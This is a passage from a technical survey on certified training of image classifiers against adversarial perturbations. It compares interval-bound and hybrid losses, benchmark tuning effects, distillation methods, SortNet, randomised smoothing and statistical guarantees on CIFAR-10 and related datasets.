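Depth is one obstacle, because IBP's errors multiply from layer to layer. At radius 24/255 on CIFAR-10, the average IBP loss before training was about 11,000 for CNN-5, 870,000 for CNN-7 and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18. Reducing a higher loss to a level that matters for robustness requires stronger regularisation of the weights, which lowers accuracy more. The coefficients that De Palma and colleagues selected for Exp-IBP fit this explanation, falling from 0.4 for CNN-5 to 0.2 for CNN-7 and 0.02 for PreActResNet18.

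Huge IBP losses also make MTL-IBP unstable. With α = 10⁻⁸, the value selected for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, an IBP loss of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ would contribute 220 million to the average and far outweigh the loss under attack. Once the IBP loss has fallen to 100, the same α makes it contribute only a millionth, which has practically no influence. Because no fixed α suits both stages, De Palma and colleagues gradually raised α and the radius used for the bounds. This helped, but MTL-IBP still failed on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

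Exp-IBP copes better because it multiplies powers of the two losses. At α = 0.02, an IBP loss of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ multiplies the result by only 2.1, and an IBP loss of 100 multiplies it by 1.1. The gradient of its logarithm shows why it keeps working as the IBP loss falls:

$$\nabla \log L_{\text{Exp}} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{adv}}}{L_{\text{adv}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{ver}}}{L_{\text{ver}}}.$$

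Each term measures a relative change, so halving the IBP loss counts the same whether it starts at 100 or 10¹⁶. In one run, the IBP loss fell from above 10¹⁷ to 2.67 between the first and second pass through the data. This sensitivity to relative change can also be a drawback. In the FGSM experiment, Exp-IBP prevented the collapse only at settings that forced the IBP loss very low, and at 8/255 it was less accurate under attack than MTL-IBP and ForwAbs.

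De Palma and colleagues attribute the poor results on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes, which they say makes it harder for a network to be both verifiable and resistant to attacks. They also suspect that PreActResNet18 lacks the capacity to keep its bounds tight on this dataset while remaining robust. No controlled experiment has tested either explanation, and CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10, which may contribute to the poor results.

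The most consistent drawback is lower clean accuracy, which appears at every radius in the long-schedule results. Clean accuracy generally fell more when IBP loss fell more. De Palma and colleagues point out that they tuned only for accuracy under attack, so tuning for clean accuracy as well might find better compromises.

Early stopping, a simpler alternative to bounds, keeps the weights that do best against a strong attack during training. De Palma and colleagues tried it with N-FGSM on PreActResNet18, choosing the weights by their accuracy under 50-step PGD on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, early stopping raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 10.34% to 12.80%, still below the bound-based methods Exp-IBP (15.88%) and ForwAbs (14.22%) at the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, it raised N-FGSM's accuracy at 24/255 from 2.20% to 4.34%, slightly above both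 bound-based methods.

### Evidence against certified training

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with four certified training methods. Certified training usually gave lower accuracy, both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 1/255, the gap was as large as 35 percentage points on unaltered images and 20 under attack.

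The gap depended on the relaxation and the radius. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack for adversarial training, the extended version of Wong and Kolter's dual method, and Fast-IBP (Shi and colleagues' shortened form of IBP training).

| Radius | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's method | Fast-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 52.4% |
| 4/255 | 49.4% | 39.1% | 41.5% |
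| 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% |

As the attack radius grew, Fast-IBP went from almost ten points behind adversarial training to slightly ahead. On MNIST it was ahead at all four radii, and at the largest, 0.4, it scored 89.6% against 67.9%. These results, which De Bartolomeis and colleagues treated as exceptions, agree with the later finding that pure IBP becomes competitive under attack at large radii on easy datasets.

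Certified training did much worse when the limit applied to the overall Euclidean length of the change instead of to each pixel. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum length of 36/255, accuracy under attack was 70.2% for adversarial training, 55.3% for Wong and Kolter's method and 15.1% for Fast-IBP. Wong and Kolter's method uses a tighter relaxation than Fast-IBP and did better, so the paradox of certified training did not appear. IBP's favourable results at large radii may therefore not hold for other kinds of perturbation region.

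De Bartolomeis and colleagues studied the cause of the gap between adversarial training and Wong and Kolter's method using artificial data, with two classes lying on concentric spheres in ten dimensions. The gap widened as the perturbation region grew and as the spheres moved closer together. It also widened when the attacker could choose among more directions, because some of these pointed more directly at the other class. All three changes increased the number of unstable ReLUs, where convex relaxations are loose. Unstable ReLUs are therefore a plausible explanation for the gap, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not change the number of them while holding everything else fixed.

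De Palma and colleagues objected that the comparison used different training schedules and optimisers for different methods, and that its adversarial training was weak. In their experiments, even N-FGSM reached 37.76% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above the 30.2% that De Bartolomeis and colleagues obtained with a ten-step attack on a different network. The objection is fair, but it mostly strengthens the negative conclusion, because better adversarial training would widen the gap wherever certified training was already behind, and would remove Fast-IBP's small lead at 8/255.

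More importantly, the two groups tested different methods and tuned them differently. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used certified training methods without an attack in the loss, with the settings that the methods' designers had recommended. De Palma and colleagues used hybrid losses and tuned them for accuracy under attack. At 8/255, Exp-IBP tuned this way reached 38.44% on CNN-7, compared with 36.50% for the best published network with an expressive loss, which earlier work had tuned for certified accuracy. In the CTBench benchmark, where methods were also tuned for certified accuracy, SABR and MTL-IBP were practically level with PGD training at this radius, at about 36%.

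### Comparison with the strongest defences

All these figures are far below the best known resistance to attacks on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for radius 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a 94-layer WideResNet (a network with very wide layers) from Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first. Its accuracy must be above the 71.1% that a separate tracker, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, lists for a 70-layer WideResNet from Peng and colleagues. The best result with bounds on CNN-7 was 38.44%, and PGD-10 reached only 40.14% on the same network, so most of the gap to the record is unrelated to the use of bounds.

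The record still matters for judging methods that use bounds, because it comes from a 94-layer network, the kind on which interval bounds work worst. If an 18-layer network starts with an IBP loss around 10¹⁶, a 94-layer one is likely to start far higher. No experiment has shown that bounds improve a defence near the top of the leaderboard. RobustBench accepts verifiably robust models and has listed one trained with CROWN-IBP, but it focuses on defences that aim to withstand attacks.

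One-step training has also improved without using verification bounds. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies for catastrophic overfitting by main strategy, such as adding noise, adapting the step size or regularising the loss. Pan's own method penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. It also resets the weights to their running average if accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 50.45% under AutoAttack with an 18-layer network. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but needed several times the computation of the fast methods.

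On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, Pan's method reached 27.15%, slightly more than the multi-step method's 26.90%. It therefore did well on a dataset where bounds had hurt performance, though De Palma and colleagues tested bounds at three times the radius. Pan compared 19 earlier fast methods, none of which trains on interval bounds, so the newest remedies have still not been compared directly with Exp-IBP or ForwAbs. The case for bounds as a defence against attacks is strongest on CIFAR-10 at radii of 16/255 and above, where N-FGSM collapses and pure IBP also certifies nearly all the accuracy it retains under attack.

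## Effects on provable robustness

Hybrid losses were designed to produce networks that a complete verifier can prove robust, so certified accuracy is the main test of whether they work. For years the published figures were hard to compare because each research group used its own training schedule, verifier and time limit, and usually copied other groups' results from their papers. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) put the main methods into one library and ran them all on CNN-7, with the same verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

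### Results under equal conditions

Mao, Balauca and Vechev also corrected faults in earlier code. Several involved batch normalisation, which relies on averages over each batch of images. Some programs changed these averages between computing the clean loss and the robust loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. Many published settings also led to severe overfitting, which a better-chosen penalty on weight size reduced. Almost every method then did better than its inventors had reported. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

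| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
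| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP, which averages an attack loss and an IBP loss, exceeds pure IBP by 11.3 points in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 8.4 points in certified accuracy. At 8/255, the two methods have nearly the same certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher. Both methods' clean accuracy remains far below the 91.27% that CNN-7 reaches with ordinary training.

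At 8/255, a better verifier could raise the MTL-IBP network's verified accuracy by at most 0.6 points, because its accuracy under attack is 36.02%. At 2/255, the corresponding limit is 3.3 points.

For networks trained only on PGD examples, Mao and colleagues list a certified accuracy of about zero because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images, which is a very small sample. De Palma checked 500 images on similar networks and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but 17.4% at 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. If the true rate were 17.4%, verification would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 15% of the time. "About zero" is therefore fair for CIFAR-10 but may be too low for Tiny ImageNet.

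### How much of the progress was tuning

Clean and certified accuracy trade off against each other, so a single pair of figures partly reflects the researcher's preferred balance. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

An automatic search produced these fronts, with 100 trials in each of three runs for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. A statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the search picked the settings most likely to extend the front. It varied the learning rate, schedule, penalties and training radius, along with each method's coefficient. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search used fast incomplete verifiers. α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, then checked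 only a selection of networks from the resulting fronts, with 1,000 seconds per image.

Using a fast verifier instead of a complete one during the search may have put hybrid methods at a slight disadvantage. Among the networks on each front, the two kinds of verifier gave similar rankings on average, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean identical rankings), but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. The search may therefore have missed some networks that a complete verifier would have ranked higher.

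The next table shows by how many percentage points MTL-IBP's certified accuracy exceeds IBP's. The first column uses the figures from the papers that CTBench took as its baselines. The last column uses the better of the two certified results that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method.

| Setting | Original papers | CTBench | Pareto study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
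| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Under fair conditions, recent methods keep most or all of their advantage at the small radii but lose their already small advantage at the two large radii. Mao and colleagues' statement that the advantage drops significantly is therefore right only for the large radii.

CROWN-IBP, whose loss contains no attack, gained more from tuning than MTL-IBP did. At 2/255, the search found a CROWN-IBP network with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in CTBench. Tuning cut MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy from 7.3 points to 3.6, so about half of the apparent benefit of adding an attack was due to poor settings for CROWN-IBP.

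The main cause seems to be a change to the training schedule. Gowal and colleagues gradually shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss, whereas later work, including CTBench, dropped the ordinary loss once the radius began to grow. Kaulen and colleagues found that this weighting was among the most influential settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, and that IBP did better when training spent more time on the ordinary loss.

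The newer methods had been under-tuned too. With better tuning, SABR's clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from the 30.58% reported in CTBench to 42.10%, and its certified accuracy rose from 20.96% to 27.42%. Several published rankings on that dataset, such as CROWN-IBP's lead over SABR in CTBench, therefore reflect differences in settings more than differences between methods.

Tuning helped little at 8/255. All four methods contributed networks to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at large radii has stalled. Results since 2018 support this conclusion. Gowal and colleagues' original IBP network had a certified accuracy of 32.04% at 8/255 that year, and the best IBP network in the new search reached 35.35%. Over the same period, certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from about 50% to 64.54%. Mao and colleagues also found that networks from different certified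 training methods make many of the same mistakes, which would be consistent with a shared limit.

### Tuning on the test images

Most of these figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results on. They can then end up choosing a setting partly because it happens to suit those images.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings. At 2/255, all the fronts found this way were worse than those from tuning on the test images, and at 8/255 almost all were. They concluded that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Some of the difference may instead come from training on fewer images, unless the networks were retrained on the full training set afterwards.

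The size of the search probably matters too. CC-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 63.70% when De Palma, Bunel and colleagues chose among only five coefficients on held-out images, almost the same as the 63.78% after tuning on test images. A search over 300 combinations of many settings has far more chances to find one that scores well by luck.

Luck also affects results through the random seed, which fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some settings from the fronts were worse than others on both measures. Standard deviations reached 0.5 points, so they disregarded smaller differences. By this standard, the certified accuracies that CTBench reports for IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 8/255 are too close to rank.

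### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones but almost impossible to verify. Two methods from 2026 use distillation to try to give certified networks some of this accuracy. In both, a student CNN-7 learns to imitate a teacher, which is an adversarially trained CNN-7 with fixed weights.

**CC-Dist**, from De Palma, makes the student match the teacher's features, meaning the values that enter the last layer. Let h(x) be the student's features and hᵗ(x) the teacher's. The ideal penalty would be the largest distance the attacker can create between them:

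$$\max_{x' \in \text{region}} \lVert h(x') - h^t(x) \rVert^2.$$

This is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, and CC-Dist approximates it in the same way. An attack gives one set of student features, h(x_adv), and IBP gives a lower limit h̲ and an upper limit h̄ for each feature. CC-Dist averages them with the coefficient α from CC-IBP:

$$\underline h_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline h, \qquad \overline h_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\overline h.$$

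For each feature i, the penalty takes whichever end of this interval is further from the teacher's value:

$$R_\alpha = \sum_i \max\big\{(\underline h_{\alpha,i} - h^t_i)^2,\; (\overline h_{\alpha,i} - h^t_i)^2\big\}.$$

The full loss is L_CC + (5/w)R_α, where w is the number of features.

In the worked network, the attack at (0, −1) gives h₁ = 1, and IBP puts h₁ in [0, 4]. If the teacher's value is 2, the penalty for this feature is 1 at α = 0 and 4 at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the interval is [0.5, 2.5] and the penalty is 2.25. The same mixing gives h₂ an upper limit of 3.5, so the last layer computes a margin of 0.5 − 3.5 + 3.5 = 0.5, the same margin that CC-IBP uses. De Palma proved that the two margins match whenever the last layer is affine, which is why both parts of the loss use the same α.

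De Palma trained each network six times with and without the teacher. The table gives the averages, with clean accuracy first.

| Setting | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

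The gains are modest but clearly larger than chance would explain, except for certified accuracy at 8/255. A robust teacher was necessary at 2/255. With a teacher given only ordinary training, certified accuracy was 62.52%, lower than with no teacher.

**AD-CERT**, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, matches output probabilities instead. Write pᵗ(x) for the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered image and pˢ(x_adv) for the student's on the attacked image. The loss is

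$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^t(x)\,\|\,p^s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL term is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Minimising it amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. L_ver is the usual IBP loss on the student and does not depend on the teacher.

The student therefore has a finite target. If there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the KL term is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, and rises beyond it. By contrast, ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows. The AD-CERT paper suggests that a finite target makes the objective smoother, although it does not measure smoothness directly.

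AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255, and 40.06% and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the gain at 8/255 seems to come from the soft labels themselves. With a teacher given only ordinary training, AD-CERT still reached 35.37% certified accuracy, compared with 34.80% for CC-IBP run in the same codebase.

### Which distillation method is better

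The designers of AD-CERT compared it with CC-Dist using the same teachers, training code and verifier.

| Setting | AD-CERT | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% |

CC-Dist was more accurate on unaltered images, while AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy. But CC-Dist ran with AD-CERT's settings, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was almost five points below the 64.60% that De Palma obtained. On Tiny ImageNet the shortfall was more than four points. AD-CERT's designers acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap, and they attribute most of it to the choice of teacher. In their own tests at 8/255, CC-Dist did better with teachers trained on a short schedule, as De Palma's were on CIFAR-10. The two programs also handle batch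 normalisation differently. The experiment shows that AD-CERT is less sensitive to such choices, but not that it would beat a well-tuned CC-Dist by five points.

The two methods also bear on whether a loss needs to be expressive, meaning that it can move continuously from the attack's loss to the IBP loss while staying between them. De Palma built CC-Dist's penalty to have the corresponding property for features. AD-CERT's loss is not expressive, because its KL term can exceed the worst-case loss. In the two-class example, a student with a margin of 7 at the true worst case has a worst-case loss of 0.0009 but a KL term of 0.38. AD-CERT still certified more images, so the AD-CERT paper suggests that tying distillation closely to expressivity may not help.

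De Palma's own experiments partly support this. At 2/255, a version of CC-Dist that compared the teacher only with the attacked features, and not with the IBP bounds, reached 81.74% clean and 64.22% certified accuracy, against 81.55% and 64.60% for the full method, in a single run of each. Distillation also raised clean accuracy for IBP-R, which is not expressive. The distillation term itself therefore doesn't seem to need expressivity. These results don't show that expressivity is unimportant overall, because AD-CERT still has a coefficient that can take it all the way to IBP training, and IBP-R, which has no such coefficient, did badly at 8/255.

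They disagree more directly about what the student should copy. De Palma found that matching outputs gave 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 64.60% for matching features. However, that version compared the teacher's outputs with CC-IBP's mixture of attacked margins and bounds, whereas AD-CERT leaves the bounds out of the comparison, so both findings could be correct.

Whether a teacher adds much to a well-tuned method is also uncertain. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR network with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, better than AD-CERT on both, and an MTL-IBP network with 30.67% certified accuracy. Neither used a teacher. At 2/255, their best MTL-IBP result of 64.54% is about half a point below AD-CERT's. These networks came from a much larger search on test images, so the comparison favours them. Nobody has yet run the same search for CC-Dist or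 AD-CERT, so De Palma's repeated runs with and without a teacher are the best evidence so far that distillation helps.

### SortNet and the limits of ReLU networks

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 among the methods in these comparisons comes from a different kind of network. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, designed SortNet so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A network with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the correct class's score falls by at most ε and a rival's rises by at most ε. The prediction is therefore robust whenever

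$$\text{margin at the unaltered image} > 2\varepsilon.$$

One ordinary pass through the network is enough for a proof, with no relaxation and no branch and bound.

It is hard to make such a network expressive enough to classify well. The obvious approach keeps ordinary layers and requires the absolute weights entering each unit to sum to at most 1. A unit that treats d inputs alike can then do little more than average them, and switching one input from 0 to 1 changes the average by only 1/d. Zhang and colleagues proved that this weakness affects whole networks. For simple logical functions such as "at least one of the d inputs is on", there are datasets on which no network of this type can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although some 1-Lipschitz function always achieves 1/2.

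Taking the maximum avoids the problem because the maximum changes by 1 when one input switches on and the rest stay off. SortNet's units therefore sort their inputs by size and take a weighted sum, with weights that shrink geometrically down the list. During training, a random estimate replaces the sorting, which keeps the computation close to that of an ordinary network.

At 8/255, SortNet has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, according to the comparison tables for both distillation methods. Its certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is also higher. AD-CERT's network has only 36.69% accuracy under attack, so better verification could not close the gap. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

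SortNet, a 2022 architecture, still outperforms every hybrid loss introduced since at 8/255, but it loses that advantage at small radii. It certifies 56.94% at 2/255 and 18.18% on Tiny ImageNet, well below the hybrid methods and close to pure IBP. Hybrid training of ReLU networks is therefore the strongest known approach only for small perturbations.

### The cost of verification

Proofs for hybrid-trained networks also take a long time. In the Pareto study, verifying MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took an average of 47 seconds per test image, or about 131 hours for a full test set of 10,000 images. At 8/255 the average was 12 seconds. Verification takes longer at the smaller radius because more images need branch and bound, which is also why complete verification helps most there.

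Most of this time is spent on images that the verifier never resolves. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total for the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours, and for SABR from 1,585 to 227 hours. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give factors of 6.3 and 7.0. The fronts kept almost the same networks, but certified accuracy was slightly lower, so short limits are better for comparing methods than for reporting final figures. On Tiny ImageNet, the researchers needed a limit of 250 seconds to recover the same fronts.

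Distillation can make verification slower still. De Palma estimated that verifying a CC-Dist network at 2/255 takes about 30 hours, compared with 20 for a CC-IBP network. AD-CERT took about seven hours to train in that setting and 73 to verify. De Palma acknowledges that such verifiers cannot check individual inputs in real time, and Kaulen and colleagues recommend designing future training methods to produce networks that are faster to verify, rather than giving verifiers more time.

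### Small networks and small images

Nearly all these results come from one seven-layer network and images of at most 64×64 pixels. On ImageNet at 64×64, CC-Dist certifies 14.12% of images at a radius of 1/255, more than twice the roughly 6% that Gowal and colleagues reached in 2018. But its clean accuracy of 28.62% is too low for most uses.

Larger networks have not helped so far. De Palma trained PreActResNet18 with CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and obtained 74.01% clean accuracy, compared with 81.59% for CNN-7. CROWN certified 53.63% of images, but the network's full certified accuracy is unknown because the complete verifier could not handle this architecture. On Tiny ImageNet, a PreActResNet18 teacher was more accurate than the CNN-7 teacher, but its student had lower clean accuracy (43.03% instead of 44.08%) and lower certified accuracy (26.09% instead of 27.40%). De Palma had trained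 the larger teacher for fewer passes over the data, which may explain part of the difference.

Kaulen and colleagues tried narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions of CNN-7 at 2/255. The wide version gave very good trade-offs, but the standard network and even a five-layer one also gave some of the best results. The limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured the smaller networks, because certified accuracy here depends on whether the verifier can finish as well as on how robust the network is, and finishing becomes harder as networks grow.

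## What each kind of guarantee covers

Certified accuracy is based on proofs about individual test images. Papers on robust training also report training losses and accuracy under attack, and other work offers probabilistic certificates or estimates for future inputs. These five kinds of result rest on different assumptions, and different findings would refute them.

| Claim | What it assumes | What would refute it |
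|---|---|---|
| The hybrid loss is low on the training images | The program computed the loss correctly | Only a computing error, since a low loss is compatible with a misclassified input in the region |
| A test image withstands a stated attack | The attack ran as described | A run of the same attack that succeeds |
| No input in one image's region changes the prediction | The verifier is sound, and the network in use computes the same function as the verified one | One input in the region with a different prediction |
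| A smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same within some distance of one input, with stated confidence | The noise is random and the attacker cannot predict it | An input within that distance that the smoothed classifier labels differently |
| The network will classify at least a stated share of future inputs correctly, even under attack | Future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, which played no part in choosing the network | A large fresh sample with a much lower share, but no single failure |

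A low hybrid loss is the weakest of these results, as the earlier example of a stalled attack showed. If a prediction survives one attack, a stronger attack may still change it. The original report would remain accurate, but the inference that the image was robust would be wrong.

### One network's test images

AD-CERT, which combines distillation with an IBP loss, produced a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 65.08% at radius 2/255. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, its designers checked the test images in stages:

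1. An image that the network misclassifies without any change counts as uncertified.
2. AutoAttack searches the region around each remaining image for an altered copy with a different label.
3. If AutoAttack fails, IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN (a version of CROWN that also optimises the slopes of the lower lines) try to prove that no such copy exists.
4. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN takes the images that are left, for up to 400 seconds each and within a total of 1,000 seconds per image.

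Subtracting the published accuracies from one another gives the share of images with each outcome. The second column gives the corresponding shares for the network's adversarially trained teacher.

| Outcome | AD-CERT network | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 65.08% | about 0% |
| Neither proved nor broken | 3.31% | about 72.41% |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 10.82% | 16.26% |
| Misclassified unaltered | 20.79% | 11.33% |

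Of the 10,000 test images, the verifier proved the AD-CERT network robust on 6,508, the attack changed a correct prediction on 1,082, and the network misclassified 2,079 without any alteration. A successful attack is as conclusive as a proof. The other 331 images remain unresolved, because either the attack missed a failure or the verifier ran out of time. The network's true robust accuracy on this test set is therefore between 65.08% and 68.39%.

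The teacher's true robust accuracy could be from about 0% to 72.41%. It may well be higher than the AD-CERT network's, since failing to find a proof is not evidence that an image is vulnerable. The figure of about 0% comes from only ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, but De Palma also found a rate close to zero in a larger check of similar networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Branch and bound needs access to the network's weights and becomes too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing, whose standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), needs only the network's predictions. It replaces the network f with a smoothed classifier, which predicts the class that f chooses most often when random noise is added to every pixel. The smoothed probability of class y is

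$$g_y(x) = \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = y\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If an attacker moves x by a short distance r, the cloud of noisy copies around the new input overlaps heavily with the old one. The probability of the predicted class therefore can't fall far, whatever f does elsewhere. If this probability was p, it remains at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The prediction cannot change while this value exceeds 1/2, which is the case whenever r < σΦ⁻¹(p). Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used σ = 0.5 on ImageNet and certified images at a distance of 0.14. At that distance, the predicted class needs to win just over 61% of the noisy copies.

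The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can compute p exactly. The certifier runs f on many noisy copies of the input, counts the votes and calculates a lower confidence limit for p. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that a public leaderboard usually requires at least 99.9% confidence. At that level, 1,950 unanimous votes show only that p is at least 0.9965, which limits the certified distance to about 1.35 when σ is 0.5. Across 10,000 inputs, it would be unsurprising for the confidence limit to exceed the true p up to ten times.

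The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so it is lost if a system uses f without the noise. It covers changes to the image up to a certain Euclidean length. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, changing every value by 2/255 gives a length of 0.43. With σ = 0.5, the guarantee would cover the whole perturbation region in the AD-CERT experiment only if f assigned the predicted class to at least about 81% of the noisy copies. For the same change per pixel value, the required length grows with the square root of the number of values, so the region is much harder to cover for large images.

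Smoothing works with almost any architecture, but certifying each input takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues' baseline used 2,000 passes through the network per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number at tens of thousands. Its method replaces most of the sampling with an analytic calculation, which cuts the computation per image nearly tenfold.

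### From test images to future inputs

The 6,508 proofs concern images that already have labels. To say something about new images, we need a statistical argument. Let V be the probability that a new, unaltered image is one that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Each test image is one trial, and the observed share, V̂, is 0.6508. If the n test images are independent draws from the same source as future images, Hoeffding's inequality gives

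$$\Pr\big[\hat V - V \ge t\big] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t with n = 10,000 gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 10{,}000}} = 0.0122.$$

With 95% confidence, V is therefore at least 65.08% − 1.22% = 63.86%. This means that at most one in twenty randomly drawn test sets would give a lower limit above the true value of V.

Mangal and colleagues show that accuracy on attacked images is at least V, whatever strategy the attacker uses. If the network classifies an image correctly and the verifier certifies it, no attacker restricted to the region can change the prediction. Their theorem assumes that the correct label never changes within the region, and that images with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart. These assumptions are reasonable for changes of 2/255, which people can hardly see.

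The calculation also assumes that the network was fixed before anyone looked at the test images. If researchers instead train 300 networks, verify all of them on the same images and keep the best, the limit must hold for all 300 at once, which replaces ln 20 with ln 6,000. The allowance rises from 1.22 to 2.09 points, and the lower limit falls to 62.99%.

No such correction is available for AD-CERT. Its designers chose the weight on the IBP loss by hand, guided by several measurements that included certified accuracy, and did not report how many networks they tried. Kaulen and colleagues note that most papers in this field do not disclose their tuning procedure. We therefore can't treat 63.86% as an established limit for this network, only as the limit that 10,000 images not used in tuning would support.

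A change in the data also makes the argument invalid. Suppose a fifth of future images come from a new camera, and the verifier certifies correct predictions on only 20% of those images. The overall rate falls to 0.8 × 65.08% + 0.2 × 20% = 56.1%, well below the calculated limit. The 6,508 proofs remain valid because they don't depend on where future images come from.

Some methods aim for a statistical guarantee from the start to save computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the work of smoothing with a cheap test, such as approving an input if the network's top score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a separate calibration set, so that at most a chosen share α of future inputs both pass the test and have a prediction that an attack has changed. If the test makes k mistakes on n noisy calibration inputs, the threshold must be strict enough that

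$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma\big).$$

The right side is smaller than α because attacks can make mistakes more common than they are on the calibration inputs. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right side is 2.7%. Up to 26 mistakes are then allowed on 1,000 calibration inputs, compared with 49 without attacks.

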